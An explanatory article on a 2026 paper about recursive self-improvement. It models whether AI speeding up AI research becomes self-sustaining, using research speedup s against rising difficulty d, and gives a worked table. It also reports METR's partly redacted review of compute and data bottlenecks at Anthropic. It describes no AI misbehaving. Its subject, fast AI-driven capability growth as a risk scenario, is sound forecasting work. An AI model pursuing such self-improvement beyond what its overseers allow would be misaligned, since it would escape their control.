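Doubling the pace of AI research would be important in itself, but it would not necessarily lead to further doublings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), by Tom Cunningham of METR and his co-authors, models how AI may speed up AI research and examines whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. In the simplest models of this kind, the answer depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does research faster, but each improvement uses up an idea and makes the next one harder to find.

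Suppose that every doubling in the quality of AI makes research *s* times as fast, and that the next doubling takes *d* times as much research as the last. Then:

Time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × d ÷ s

If *s* is larger than *d*, each doubling takes less time than the one before, without any further help. If *d* is larger, progress slows down even though AI is doing the research. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

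| Research speed per doubling (s) | Research needed per doubling (d) | First four doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 12, 9.8, 7.9, 6.4 | Accelerates |
| 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Stays steady |
| 1.6 times | 2 times | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 | Slows down |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 64 months. In practice, chips, electricity or the laws of physics would set a limit first, but quality could double many times before that.

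Limited computing power can also keep *s* low from the start. If progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, doubling only the amount of work makes research about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2). The loop then sustains itself only if *d* is below 1.4. METR therefore looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments. It found none that seemed likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the details.

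METR's estimate of 2 doesn't determine which row of the table applies. Anthropic's spending has been growing quickly, and growing inputs can speed up progress for years even if *d* is larger than *s*. In that case, the loop would slow down once investors stopped paying for more. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently. Such signs would be expected early in a self-sustaining loop, but rapid growth in spending could also produce them. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to estimate how much of each new gain Anthropic would have made with constant staff and computing power, and most of the data they need are in the part of METR's report that Anthropic removed.
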